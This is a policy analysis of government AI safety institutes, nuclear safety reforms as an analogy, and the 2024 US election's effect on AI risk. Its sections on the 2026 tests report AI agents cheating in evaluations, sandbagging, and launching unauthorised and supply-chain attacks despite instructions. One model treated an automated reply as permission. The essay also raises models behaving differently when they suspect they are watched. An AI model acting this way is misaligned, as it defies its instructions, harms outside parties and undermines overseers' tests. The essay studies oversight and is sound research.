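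The American nuclear industry's safety record improved a great deal. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Engineers' estimates of core damage frequency, the chance per year that a reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged, also fell. No American power reactor has melted down since.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the NRC and INPO. All American plants came under both at about the same time, so there are no unaffected plants for comparison. Operators were also gaining experience, and companies had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. Some of the worst plants closed, which would improve the average. Shutdowns became rarer in other countries too, though foreign operators had copied some of the American reforms. Part of the fall in estimated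 core damage frequency may come from better calculations instead of safer reactors.

Meltdowns are so rare that we can conclude little from their absence. The table shows what to expect from a hypothetical industry with 100 reactors over 40 years.

| Chance of a meltdown per reactor per year | Expected meltdowns in 40 years | Chance of none |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 67% |
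| 1 in 20,000 | 0.2 | 82% |

Suppose someone thinks reforms are equally likely to have left the risk at 1 in 5,000 or cut it to 1 in 20,000. After 40 years without a meltdown, they should still give the first possibility a 35% chance. This is why analysts rely on shutdowns and near misses, which happen often enough to count.

Those measures can miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC and INPO had both been inspecting the plant for years.

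The reforms meet part of the test for a critical juncture, because they have lasted more than four decades and would probably have come later or in a weaker form without the stuck valve. But after the accident, the companies had such strong reasons to cooperate that they would likely have formed some kind of joint body whoever was in charge. Probably only the details could easily have been different, such as how severely INPO would grade its members. Estimates of the effect of founding INPO should therefore compare it with a weaker joint body rather than with none, which makes the effect smaller.

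### From reactors to AI

Some of the nuclear reforms would be easier to copy in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A government could station inspectors at all of them with a fairly small staff. The developers also share an interest in preventing a disaster that could bring harsh regulation on everyone. But in 1979 most American power companies had local monopolies, so they lost little by telling each other about their mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a detailed account of a failure may reveal how a new model works. Unless the law required them to share such accounts, they would probably share less than the power companies did.

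A bigger difference is that AI changes faster than reactors did. The improvement in reactor shutdowns took well over a decade, but the reactors changed little in that time, so a lesson from 1980 was still useful in 1995. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and the new one may have abilities that nobody tested for in the old one. If the dangerous period begins in two or three years, an agency that improves as gradually as INPO did would help mainly if it already existed.

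Researchers also know much less about how an AI catastrophe would happen than about how a nuclear accident would. Nuclear engineers can trace the steps from a stuck valve to a melted core, test many of the parts and estimate how often each one fails. Nobody has a comparable record for loss of control of AI. Officials could count smaller incidents, such as agents breaking out of a test environment, but the count might fall because models had become safer or because they had become better at avoiding detection. A developer could also train its models to pass safety tests without making them safe in other situations.

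The finding that individual leaders had the most influence where nobody could stop them may also apply to some decisions in democracies, because even a democratic president can take some actions without the legislature's approval. In June 2026, for example, the US government used an export-control letter to make Anthropic take two models offline, which needed no vote in Congress. A change of president could plausibly have more effect on decisions like that than on a law that needs majorities in both chambers. This is an inference from studies of growth and political institutions. None of them tested it, and researchers cannot repeat the studies with AI catastrophes as the outcome.

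## What have government AI safety institutes changed?

Britain and the United States each founded an institute in 2023 to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Their staff have since found many ways around developers' safeguards, and developers have fixed some of the weaknesses. There is no public record of either institute stopping a release.

### How the institutes fared when governments changed

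The British institute, usually called AISI, belongs to a government department. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Department of Commerce.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Founded under | Rishi Sunak, Conservative | Joe Biden, Democrat |
| Early funding | £100 million, first given to the taskforce it replaced | Up to $10 million in its first annual budget |
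| Name since 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Testing so far | Over 30 models by October 2025 | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The British count comes from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the American one from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two counts are not comparable, because an institute can evaluate the same model several times.

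The British institute, AISI, had more money from the start. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it wanted to test. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* still called it the world's best-funded government AI body.

Labour took power from the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute. That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the new government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning an act of Parliament would define its role. This would make it harder to close and might give it powers over developers. By July 2025 ministers sounded less keen. When an MP asked about statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the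 point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

The name "AI Security Institute", adopted in February 2025, suggested that the government cared more about criminals and hostile states than about AI escaping human control. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, though Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* reports that he also added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. In a letter about the institute, Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. In 2026 the institute was still studying risks from the models themselves, testing whether AI agents could break out of closed environments, whether they cheated and whether they would sabotage safety research.

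In the United States, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the AI safety institute's new name in June 2025 as a break with regulation that used national security as a pretext. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the renamed centre kept testing for much the same cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* says it later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. More developers gave access under Trump than under Biden, but the institute had little more than a year under Biden to reach agreements.

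Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director of the American centre after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. The president's order of June 2026 then gave much of the work on AI models' cyber abilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director helps set the classified standard for dangerous models and decides which models meet it.

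Both institutes survived a change of ruling party, and renaming them affected their work less than the announcements implied. They would still be fairly easy to close. American lawmakers have drafted bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May 2026.

### Britain's access depends on Washington

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so AISI relies on the goodwill of American companies. In September 2026 it became clear that AISI also relies on the goodwill of the American government. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, which it had offered only to a group of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary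 committee that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

It is unclear how much access to AI models Britain lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says the Trump administration had blocked testing by non-US bodies. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

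AISI and CAISI also belong to an international network, which had ten member bodies when it first met in November 2024. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members try to agree on testing methods so that officials in one country can interpret another's test results. AISI lists a joint exercise on testing AI agents in July 2025 and a meeting in Seoul a year later. The network cannot compel developers to do anything, and membership did not protect Britain's access in September 2026. China was not a founding member, although its developers publish some of the most capable open models. Britain and the United States have done most of the joint testing of named models, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

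### From access to a release decision

CAISI tests a model after its developer agrees to share it. Developers often provide a version with weakened safeguards or none, so evaluators can learn what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Evaluators can also work on classified computer systems, where they can use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that a private tester could not see.

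The evaluators then use several methods. Automated sets of questions give a quick impression of what a model knows. Specialists spend longer trying to get dangerous help from it or to break its safeguards. In human uplift studies, researchers measure whether novices or students do better at a potentially harmful task with the model's help. Researchers can also give an AI agent a goal inside a simulated computer network and watch what it does.

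Interpreting test results takes judgement. AISI has found that a model's measured ability changes when evaluators let it use more computing power, so a test that tightly limits computing power can make a dangerous model look harmless. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes beyond its task or breaks rules it was given. Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it.

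The institute then reports its findings to the developer, usually in private. Ilott and Leung say that AISI cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The developer decides whether to fix the fault, delay the model, restrict it to a few customers or release it unchanged.

### Findings that led to fixes, and findings that did not

OpenAI and Anthropic reported the clearest successes in September 2025. OpenAI said CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. It also received more than a dozen reports from AISI about its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the institutes had found a general way around its safeguards, which led it to redesign part of them. Both companies had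 an interest in appearing cooperative, but they also had to admit that their own tests had missed something.

AI models' safeguards have become harder to break since the institutes began. A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the British technology department (DSIT), the time that experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Developers did most of the work of strengthening the safeguards, and nobody has measured how much less they would have done without AISI. AISI's experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and several hours' work would not deter a determined group.

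All these fixes concern misuse. They made it harder for a person to get dangerous help from a model or to hijack it, but they do little to prevent loss of control if the model itself has harmful goals. Repairing a safeguard also costs much less than cancelling a product, so a developer's quick response to a jailbreak is weak evidence that it would give up a valuable model.

Some findings come too late to affect a release. If evaluators find a dangerous ability in an open model after publication, the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. AISI reported in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

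In other cases it is hard to tell whether the institute had an effect. In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a well-defended simulated company network. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had tighter safeguards against giving high-risk cyber help, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. AISI may not have caused that difference, because its test deliberately used models without the public safeguards. The result did change the government's advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their risks and disconnect any system that did not need the internet.

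### What the 2026 tests found about loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capability, harmful propensity and opportunity as the three conditions for loss of control. In 2026 AISI produced evidence on all three.

In its August report on opportunity, AISI described an embarrassing incident in its own tests. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack. By then it had improved the security of its test environment, though it said that work remained. The incident shows that testing adds some danger, since evaluators give capable models hacking tasks and sometimes remove their safeguards.

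In September AISI published evidence of propensity. It had given OpenAI models a security task in a simulated environment and counted how often they carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software that the target depends on. Nobody had asked for such an attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results:

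| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

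The experiment shows a model acting against its instructions, but people could still have stopped it. AISI had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour. More importantly, the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. It could have attacked more freely because it thought nobody would be hurt, or behaved better because it thought someone was watching. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

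The December test measured AI models' capability to attack Zero Energy, a network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

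Those figures overstate the threat to a well-run company in some respects. No human defenders were watching the network, AISI had turned off some of the usual protections, and a configuration error gave the models an easier starting point than AISI had intended. But more computing power or help from a person could have improved the models' results. AISI's staff had expected the test to challenge new models for much longer. If every new model passes it, they cannot use it to tell which is the most dangerous.

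### What would have happened without them

If Britain had not founded AISI, developers would still have tested their own models, and private evaluators such as METR would have tested some of them too. AISI recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, many of whom would probably have worked on AI safety elsewhere. It also relies on outside expertise. For example, the American security company SpecterOps helped it build the Zero Energy network.

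The incidents of July 2026 suggest that private testing leaves gaps. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its servers before OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic checked its own models only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to, and found that they had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had reached the internet because Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner had misunderstood the test environment's setup. An independent institute might catch such mistakes, though AISI had a similar failure.

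Some of AISI's findings depend on what others have already discovered. It says information from earlier incidents was valuable in assessing GPT-6 Astra, and that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains unsolved. If evaluators mostly look for dangers that have already appeared, a developer that reads the same incident reports could run the same tests. An institute is most useful when it finds something the developer would have overlooked or preferred to ignore.

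Institutes can use classified information and report directly to governments, advantages that private evaluators would struggle to match. But governments can also learn of dangers in other ways. For example, the publicly reported warning before the United States restricted the models Mythos and Fable in June 2026 came from Amazon. AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

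### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% without an institute. To estimate how much an institute would lower it, she can multiply the baseline by three probabilities:

reduction = 10% × (chance that it tests the dangerous system in time) × (chance that it alone finds the fault) × (chance that someone acts).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and all the values below are illustrative.

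| Case | Tests in time | Alone finds the fault | Someone acts | Reduction in basis points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pessimistic | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Optimistic | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 144 |

The middle case gives 10% × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15%, or 15 basis points. The optimistic result is 360 times the pessimistic one. Between those two cases, the chance that the institute alone finds the fault differs by a factor of 15, the chance of action by a factor of 6, and the chance of testing in time by a factor of 4.

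The record is most informative about timely testing. AISI and CAISI have examined many of the leading models before release, which alone would support a figure above 0.5 for timely testing. But AISI did not examine Mythos 5.1 before release, and a test shortly before release would come too late for a catastrophe that begins inside a developer, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

Developers have repaired safeguards quickly, but nobody has publicly shown that a developer would abandon a profitable model because an institute objected. The 0.6 estimate therefore looks high unless governments gain the power to make developers stop, or the evidence is alarming enough that the developer wants to stop anyway.

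The record has the least evidence on how often an institute finds something that everyone else would miss. Developers and institutes could estimate this by searching the same model separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the developer finds 40 faults and the institute finds 20, of which 15 appear on both lists. The developer found 15 of the institute's 20 faults, or 75%. If it finds the same share of all faults, there are about 40 / 0.75 = 53 in total, and the 5 that only the institute found are about 9% of them. That share is close to the middle case, but it is probably too high, because faults that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other, so the true total is probably more than 53. Catastrophic faults may also be harder to find than ordinary ones.

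The calculation assumes that acting on the finding prevents the catastrophe completely. If there is a 50% chance that another developer would soon build a system with the same fault and nobody would stop it, the middle estimate falls to 7.5 basis points. The calculation also leaves out AISI's other work. AISI gives away its testing software and runs the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million with its partners and funded a first group of 60 research projects. That research could lower the risk by helping developers build safer systems, even if AISI never tests the dangerous model.

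### The main criticisms

Critics object that testing is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can refuse. De Zoete replies that trusted relationships have given AISI access to models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Companies also give voluntary testers things that a law might not secure, such as models with weakened safeguards and their engineers' time. This is a good argument while developers want to cooperate, but the dangerous case is when they don't. Australia plans to make independent evaluation a condition of operating there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A regulator would enforce the requirement, and Australia's own safety institute would supply expertise. The government announced the plan in November 2026 without a draft law, so it is too early to say whether a country with no frontier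 developer can make such a requirement work.

Critics also complain that neither institute can stop a release. When Narayan announced new AI protections in October 2026, he told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Defenders of the present system reply that scientists should supply evidence and elected governments should decide. This arrangement works only if a government has the legal power to act and learns of the danger early enough to use it. Britain could restrict a model at home, but it has little power over an American company's training run.

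Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well the institutes work. In September 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet MPs (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a model's dangerous abilities could help someone use them. As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists suggests having government-funded research centres with security clearance check the NSA's assessments. These centres could see the evidence without making it public.

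The most serious criticism is false assurance. An institute can miss a fault, and a developer or minister may then relax because the model has passed. In the middle case above, the institute lowers the risk by 15 basis points. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a developer builds a dangerous system but stops it with a precaution of its own. If the institute tests that system half the time, misses the fault in 90% of those tests, and a clean result leads the developer to drop the precaution once in 100 such cases, the added risk is

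20% × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09%, or 9 basis points.

The net benefit falls from 15 to 6 basis points. If developers dropped the precaution more than about once in 60 such cases, the institute would do more harm than good.

Favorable test results from an institute could lead a developer to drop its own precautions. AISI says it never endorses a model as safe, and its published results offer little reassurance anyway, since its experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. No developer is known to have dropped a precaution because of favorable results, but a company would have little reason to announce that it had. The risk could grow if institutes gained the power to approve releases, because a developer could then cite official permission. A law could reduce the risk by requiring developers to keep their own precautions whatever an institute finds.

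## How much did the 2024 US presidential election matter?

In autumn 2024, a group of volunteers campaigning for Kamala Harris, many of them from AI safety circles, published an estimate that a Harris victory over Donald Trump would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI before 2032 by 1.25 percentage points. They described their figures as "extremely rough and made up", but they set out their steps, so others could dispute each one.

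### The volunteers' calculation

| Step | Figure |
|---|---:|
| Chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2032 | 25% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe before 2032 if AGI arrives and Harris wins | 30% |
| The same if Trump wins | 35% |
| Reduction in risk if Harris wins: 25% × 5 points | 1.25 points |
| Reduction after doubling to include other risks | 2.5 points |
| Chance that $10 million in donations changes the winner | 0.16% |
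| Reduction in risk per $10 million: 2.5 points × 0.16% | 0.4 basis points |

The volunteers doubled their estimate of the benefit to account for AI catastrophes after 2032, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, lasting totalitarianism and the effect on later elections. They assumed that together these mattered as much as AI before 2032, and they considered this assumption conservative. Half of the final estimate therefore comes from this assumption, and some of that half has nothing to do with AI.

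They used a separate model to estimate the chance that donations would change the winner. They assumed that $2,000 would gain one net vote for Harris in a swing state, so $10 million would gain 5,000. Polling put Trump 1.7 points ahead in Pennsylvania, and they drew a bell curve of possible results around that margin to estimate the chance that he would win the state by fewer than 5,000 votes. They then allowed for a 35% chance that Pennsylvania would decide the election, and for three quarters of the money going to states where it would do less good. The resulting estimate was 0.11% to 0.46%.

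The 0.16% figure may be too high. It implies about a 0.8% chance that Trump would win Pennsylvania by fewer than 5,000 votes, but a professional election modeller the volunteers consulted gave only about a 0.7% chance that Harris would lose the state by fewer than 10,000. Others thought such a close result was more likely.

Trump won Pennsylvania by 1.7 points, or about 120,000 votes, as the polling had suggested. Harris would have needed roughly 230,000 more votes across Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin to win the election, which would have cost $460 million at $2,000 per vote. The volunteers' model could still be right, since something with a 1 in 600 chance of working will usually fail.

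### Where the five points came from

The gap between 30% and 35% is the hardest part of the estimate to check. The volunteers compared the candidates on 12 traits that might matter in a leader facing dangerous AI. They favoured Harris on eight, including caution, respect for democratic norms and the ability to recognise a good argument. They favoured Trump on three, including his willingness to try unusual policies and his record of completing projects quickly. They could not say which candidate better appreciated the risks of AI. They gave no method for turning these judgements into percentages, so someone who agreed with all 12 judgements could still have chosen a gap of half a percentage point or 20 points.

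One commenter called the two percentages "very shaky". He said his own guesses might be as far apart as 20% and 50%, and he knew too little to be sure which candidate should get the lower figure. Doubt about the direction can greatly reduce the expected effect. For example, a forecaster who was 60% sure that a Harris victory would lower the risk by 5 points if AGI arrives, and 40% sure that it would raise it by 5, should expect an overall reduction of 0.25 points, compared with 1.25 if they were certain it would lower the risk.

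The volunteers also cited a survey from March 2024, when Joe Biden was still the Democratic candidate. It asked 26 experts on AI safety and governance how much better the future would be in expectation if Biden won instead of Trump. The median answer was 9% and the mean was 25%. The volunteers' AI figures imply a much smaller difference. They put the chance of avoiding catastrophe before 2032 at 92.5% under Harris and 91.25% under Trump, which makes the future about 1.4% better under Harris if only survival counts. The experts may have expected a larger effect on the risk, or they may have been considering how good life would be for the survivors. The survey is weak evidence for any particular estimate about Harris because it had only 26 respondents and asked about Biden.

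The period in the estimate is also longer than a presidential term. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in each of the seven years from 2025 to 2031, the winner of the 2024 election would be in office when it arrived in only four sevenths of cases. If a president made no difference after leaving office, the gap during the term would have to be 5 × 7/4 = 8.75 points to average 5 points over the period. A smaller gap would be enough if the president's decisions had lasting effects.

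The result depends even more on a person's baseline estimate of the risk. The figures of 30% and 35% imply that a Harris victory would remove one seventh of the risk. For someone who accepted that proportion but put the risk under Trump at 0.1%, the election outcome would change the risk by about 1.4 basis points, compared with 125 for the volunteers.

### Arguments that the estimate had the wrong sign

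The volunteers thought Trump was less likely than Harris to defend Taiwan, which might make a Chinese invasion more likely. A commenter pointed out that an invasion could destroy the main source of advanced chips and so slow AI development. One of the volunteers replied that Trump's ambiguity about Taiwan might lead to crises that escalated into something much worse, but said they had no strong opinion about which candidate would handle the island better. A chip shortage would give safety researchers more time, but the accompanying conflict between the two leading AI powers would make an agreement to slow down much harder to reach.

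Another commenter argued that less democracy might help, because fewer people would have to be convinced before a government could stop a dangerous technology. He also thought war would make strict laws easier to pass, citing the US government's takeover of the railways during the First World War. But governments at war have mostly used such powers to produce more weapons, and they might do the same with AI. Someone else replied that an authoritarian state could use an obedient AGI to cause enormous suffering. The volunteers' main worry was similar. They thought the character of whoever was in charge of AGI would matter a great deal, and they saw Trump's desire for power as a danger in itself.

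It was also unclear how much Harris worried about extinction. In a speech in London in November 2023, she said AI could endanger human existence, then asked whether, if an elderly man lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, that was not "existential for him". A reader of an earlier draft of the volunteers' case thought she was rejecting concern about extinction, and the volunteers rewrote the passage to say that she tended to focus on present harms. Another reader thought the Biden administration's record was better evidence than any speech, because it had founded the US AI safety institute and obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies. Another objection was that AI companies might persuade a Harris administration to drop safety rules. A Democratic governor had just vetoed California's main AI safety bill.

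*The EA Case for Trump 2024* (Hammond, 2024) argued that Trump would handle AGI better. Hammond drew on political scientists who describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of interest groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. He expected few interest groups to press for action on the dangers of AGI, because those dangers were still mostly theoretical. He thought Democrats would concentrate on bias and discrimination, and that groups such as teachers' unions would resist the reforms that AGI required. His model for a Republican response was Operation Warp Speed, which sped up COVID-19 vaccines in Trump's first term. He traced the programme to economists in the administration who had studied vaccine production before the pandemic. Hammond sat on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration, and said its members took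 the risks of AGI seriously. He also thought it vital that the United States reach AGI before China.

Operation Warp Speed is good evidence that the first Trump administration could move fast in an emergency. But it subsidised manufacturers to get a product to the public sooner, so it is weak evidence of whether officials would make companies delay a product, which a government might have to do to prevent loss of control. Hammond's report about the committee was private information that readers couldn't check.

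### What the administration did

Analysts expected Harris and Trump to have much in common on AI. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published the day before the vote, predicted that security concerns, the aims of American technology companies and competition with China would heavily influence either administration. Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance* found "some surprising overlap" between the AI policies of Trump's first term and Biden's. The campaign added little information. According to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024), Harris that September became the first candidate to mention AI in a general election presidential debate.

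The last column of the table is a judgement about what Harris would have done.

| Date | Decision | Under Harris |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump repeals Biden's order on AI safety | Almost certainly not |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI | Probably not in this form |
| 23 July 2025 | The AI Action Plan lists more than 90 federal measures | Much of it, with less deregulation |
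| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Probably not |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Officials approve nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies | Probably far fewer |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump invites developers to share new models with the government early | Probably something similar |
| June 2026 | An export-control letter takes two Anthropic models offline | Unknown |
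| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord | Unknown |

The repeal of Biden's executive order on AI is the clearest example of a decision that Harris would probably have made differently. She had helped to launch the order, while the Republican platform had promised to repeal it, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. Republican voters hadn't demanded the repeal. *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* cites a poll in which 64% of them supported the order.

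The order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government the results of their safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements to let the US institute test their models, and those agreements stayed in force after the repeal, so officials still learned a good deal about the leading models. But a company that refused to share its results was no longer breaking a federal rule.

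Chip exports may have mattered more. Biden's administration began restricting them to China in 2022 and was still adding controls in its last weeks. By Barnett's estimate of what a frontier training run needs, 900,000 chips would be enough for 9 to 90 runs at once. But Chinese companies will use many of the chips to serve customers rather than to train models, and Nvidia would have lobbied Harris for sales too. It is also unclear whether the sales raise the risk. They help more developers approach the frontier, but access to American chips might give China less reason to treat AI as a race it must win alone.

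Trump and Harris would also have appointed different people. In December 2024, Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency. The volunteers expected Harris to keep many of Biden's staff, who had good relations with AI safety researchers. Appointments can affect many decisions that nobody foresees during a campaign, so they may be one of the main ways an election changes AI risk, but their effects are hard to trace.

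Some of what happened in AI under Trump would probably have happened under Harris too. The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and lists the plan's pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Harris would have used milder language, but she would probably also have supported building data centres, since Biden signed an order opening federal land to them in his last week in office. The Action Plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of frontier models, which Harris would have supported. The day after the inauguration, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a huge data-centre project, at the White House. It involved no government money, so the companies would probably have gone ahead whoever was president.

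Britain moved from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, the opposite direction from the United States, yet both countries took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI safety institutes within four months of each other in 2025. This suggests that some of the change in Washington came from a wider shift in opinion. But this evidence is limited, because Britain changed the name a few weeks after Trump took office and may have wanted to please him.

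Harris would also have struggled to pass a strict AI law. Republicans won the Senate in 2024 partly by taking seats in West Virginia and Montana, where she could not have helped her party. She would have had to rely on executive orders, which her successor could have repealed as quickly as Trump repealed Biden's.

Some decisions about AI depended on events after the election. In June 2026, officials were reacting to new models with unusual hacking abilities. A Harris administration would have faced similar models, since the election did little to change how fast the leading companies improved them. It might have imposed binding rules, relied on the companies' promises, or done nothing until something went wrong. Nobody can tell from her record whether she would have used export controls against an American company, or whether China would have negotiated with her on the same terms.

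### Change within one presidency

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Nineteen months later, the same administration signed an accord in which frontier developers promised internal controls and outside audits.

The largest step between those two points was the order of June 2026. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) calls it a "notable evolution" in the administration's position. Trump called off the May signing after the White House had already invited technology executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) notes that the final text was almost identical to a draft that had leaked on 22 May. But the signed order reduced the time the government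 gets with a new model before other trusted partners receive it from up to 90 days to up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. Trump's hesitation over a few days may therefore have shortened government testers' time with each new model by up to two months, and a different president might have kept the 90 days.

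The administration's view of regulation has changed less than its view of the danger. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting American success to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The September accord is voluntary. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says this second order places no obligations on companies and has no penalties. In November, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that people must watch the technology carefully, but that the United States opposed "any form of strict regulation", according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026).

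The administration's large shift towards the kind of policy that Harris might have started with doesn't show that the election mattered little, because the incidents that changed officials' minds in 2026 would probably have changed minds in a Harris administration too. If government control over AI were rated from 0 to 10, Trump might start at 2 and Harris at 4. Incidents that moved him to 4 might have moved her to 6, leaving the gap as large as it was on election day. The gap would have narrowed only if the incidents had less effect on her, perhaps because she had already taken the obvious precautions.

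The same scale can show how reliably the candidates' starting positions indicate who would be stricter later. Suppose each candidate's position would change unpredictably during the term, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the two changes are unrelated, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8, and there is a 76% chance that Harris would still favour more control than Trump at the end of the term. If the changes have a correlation of 0.75, because both candidates would react to the same events, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 and the chance rises to 92%. These illustrative numbers suggest that candidates' records can be a fair guide to which of them would be the stricter president, even when they are a poor guide to what either would do.

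### Forecasting from a candidate's record

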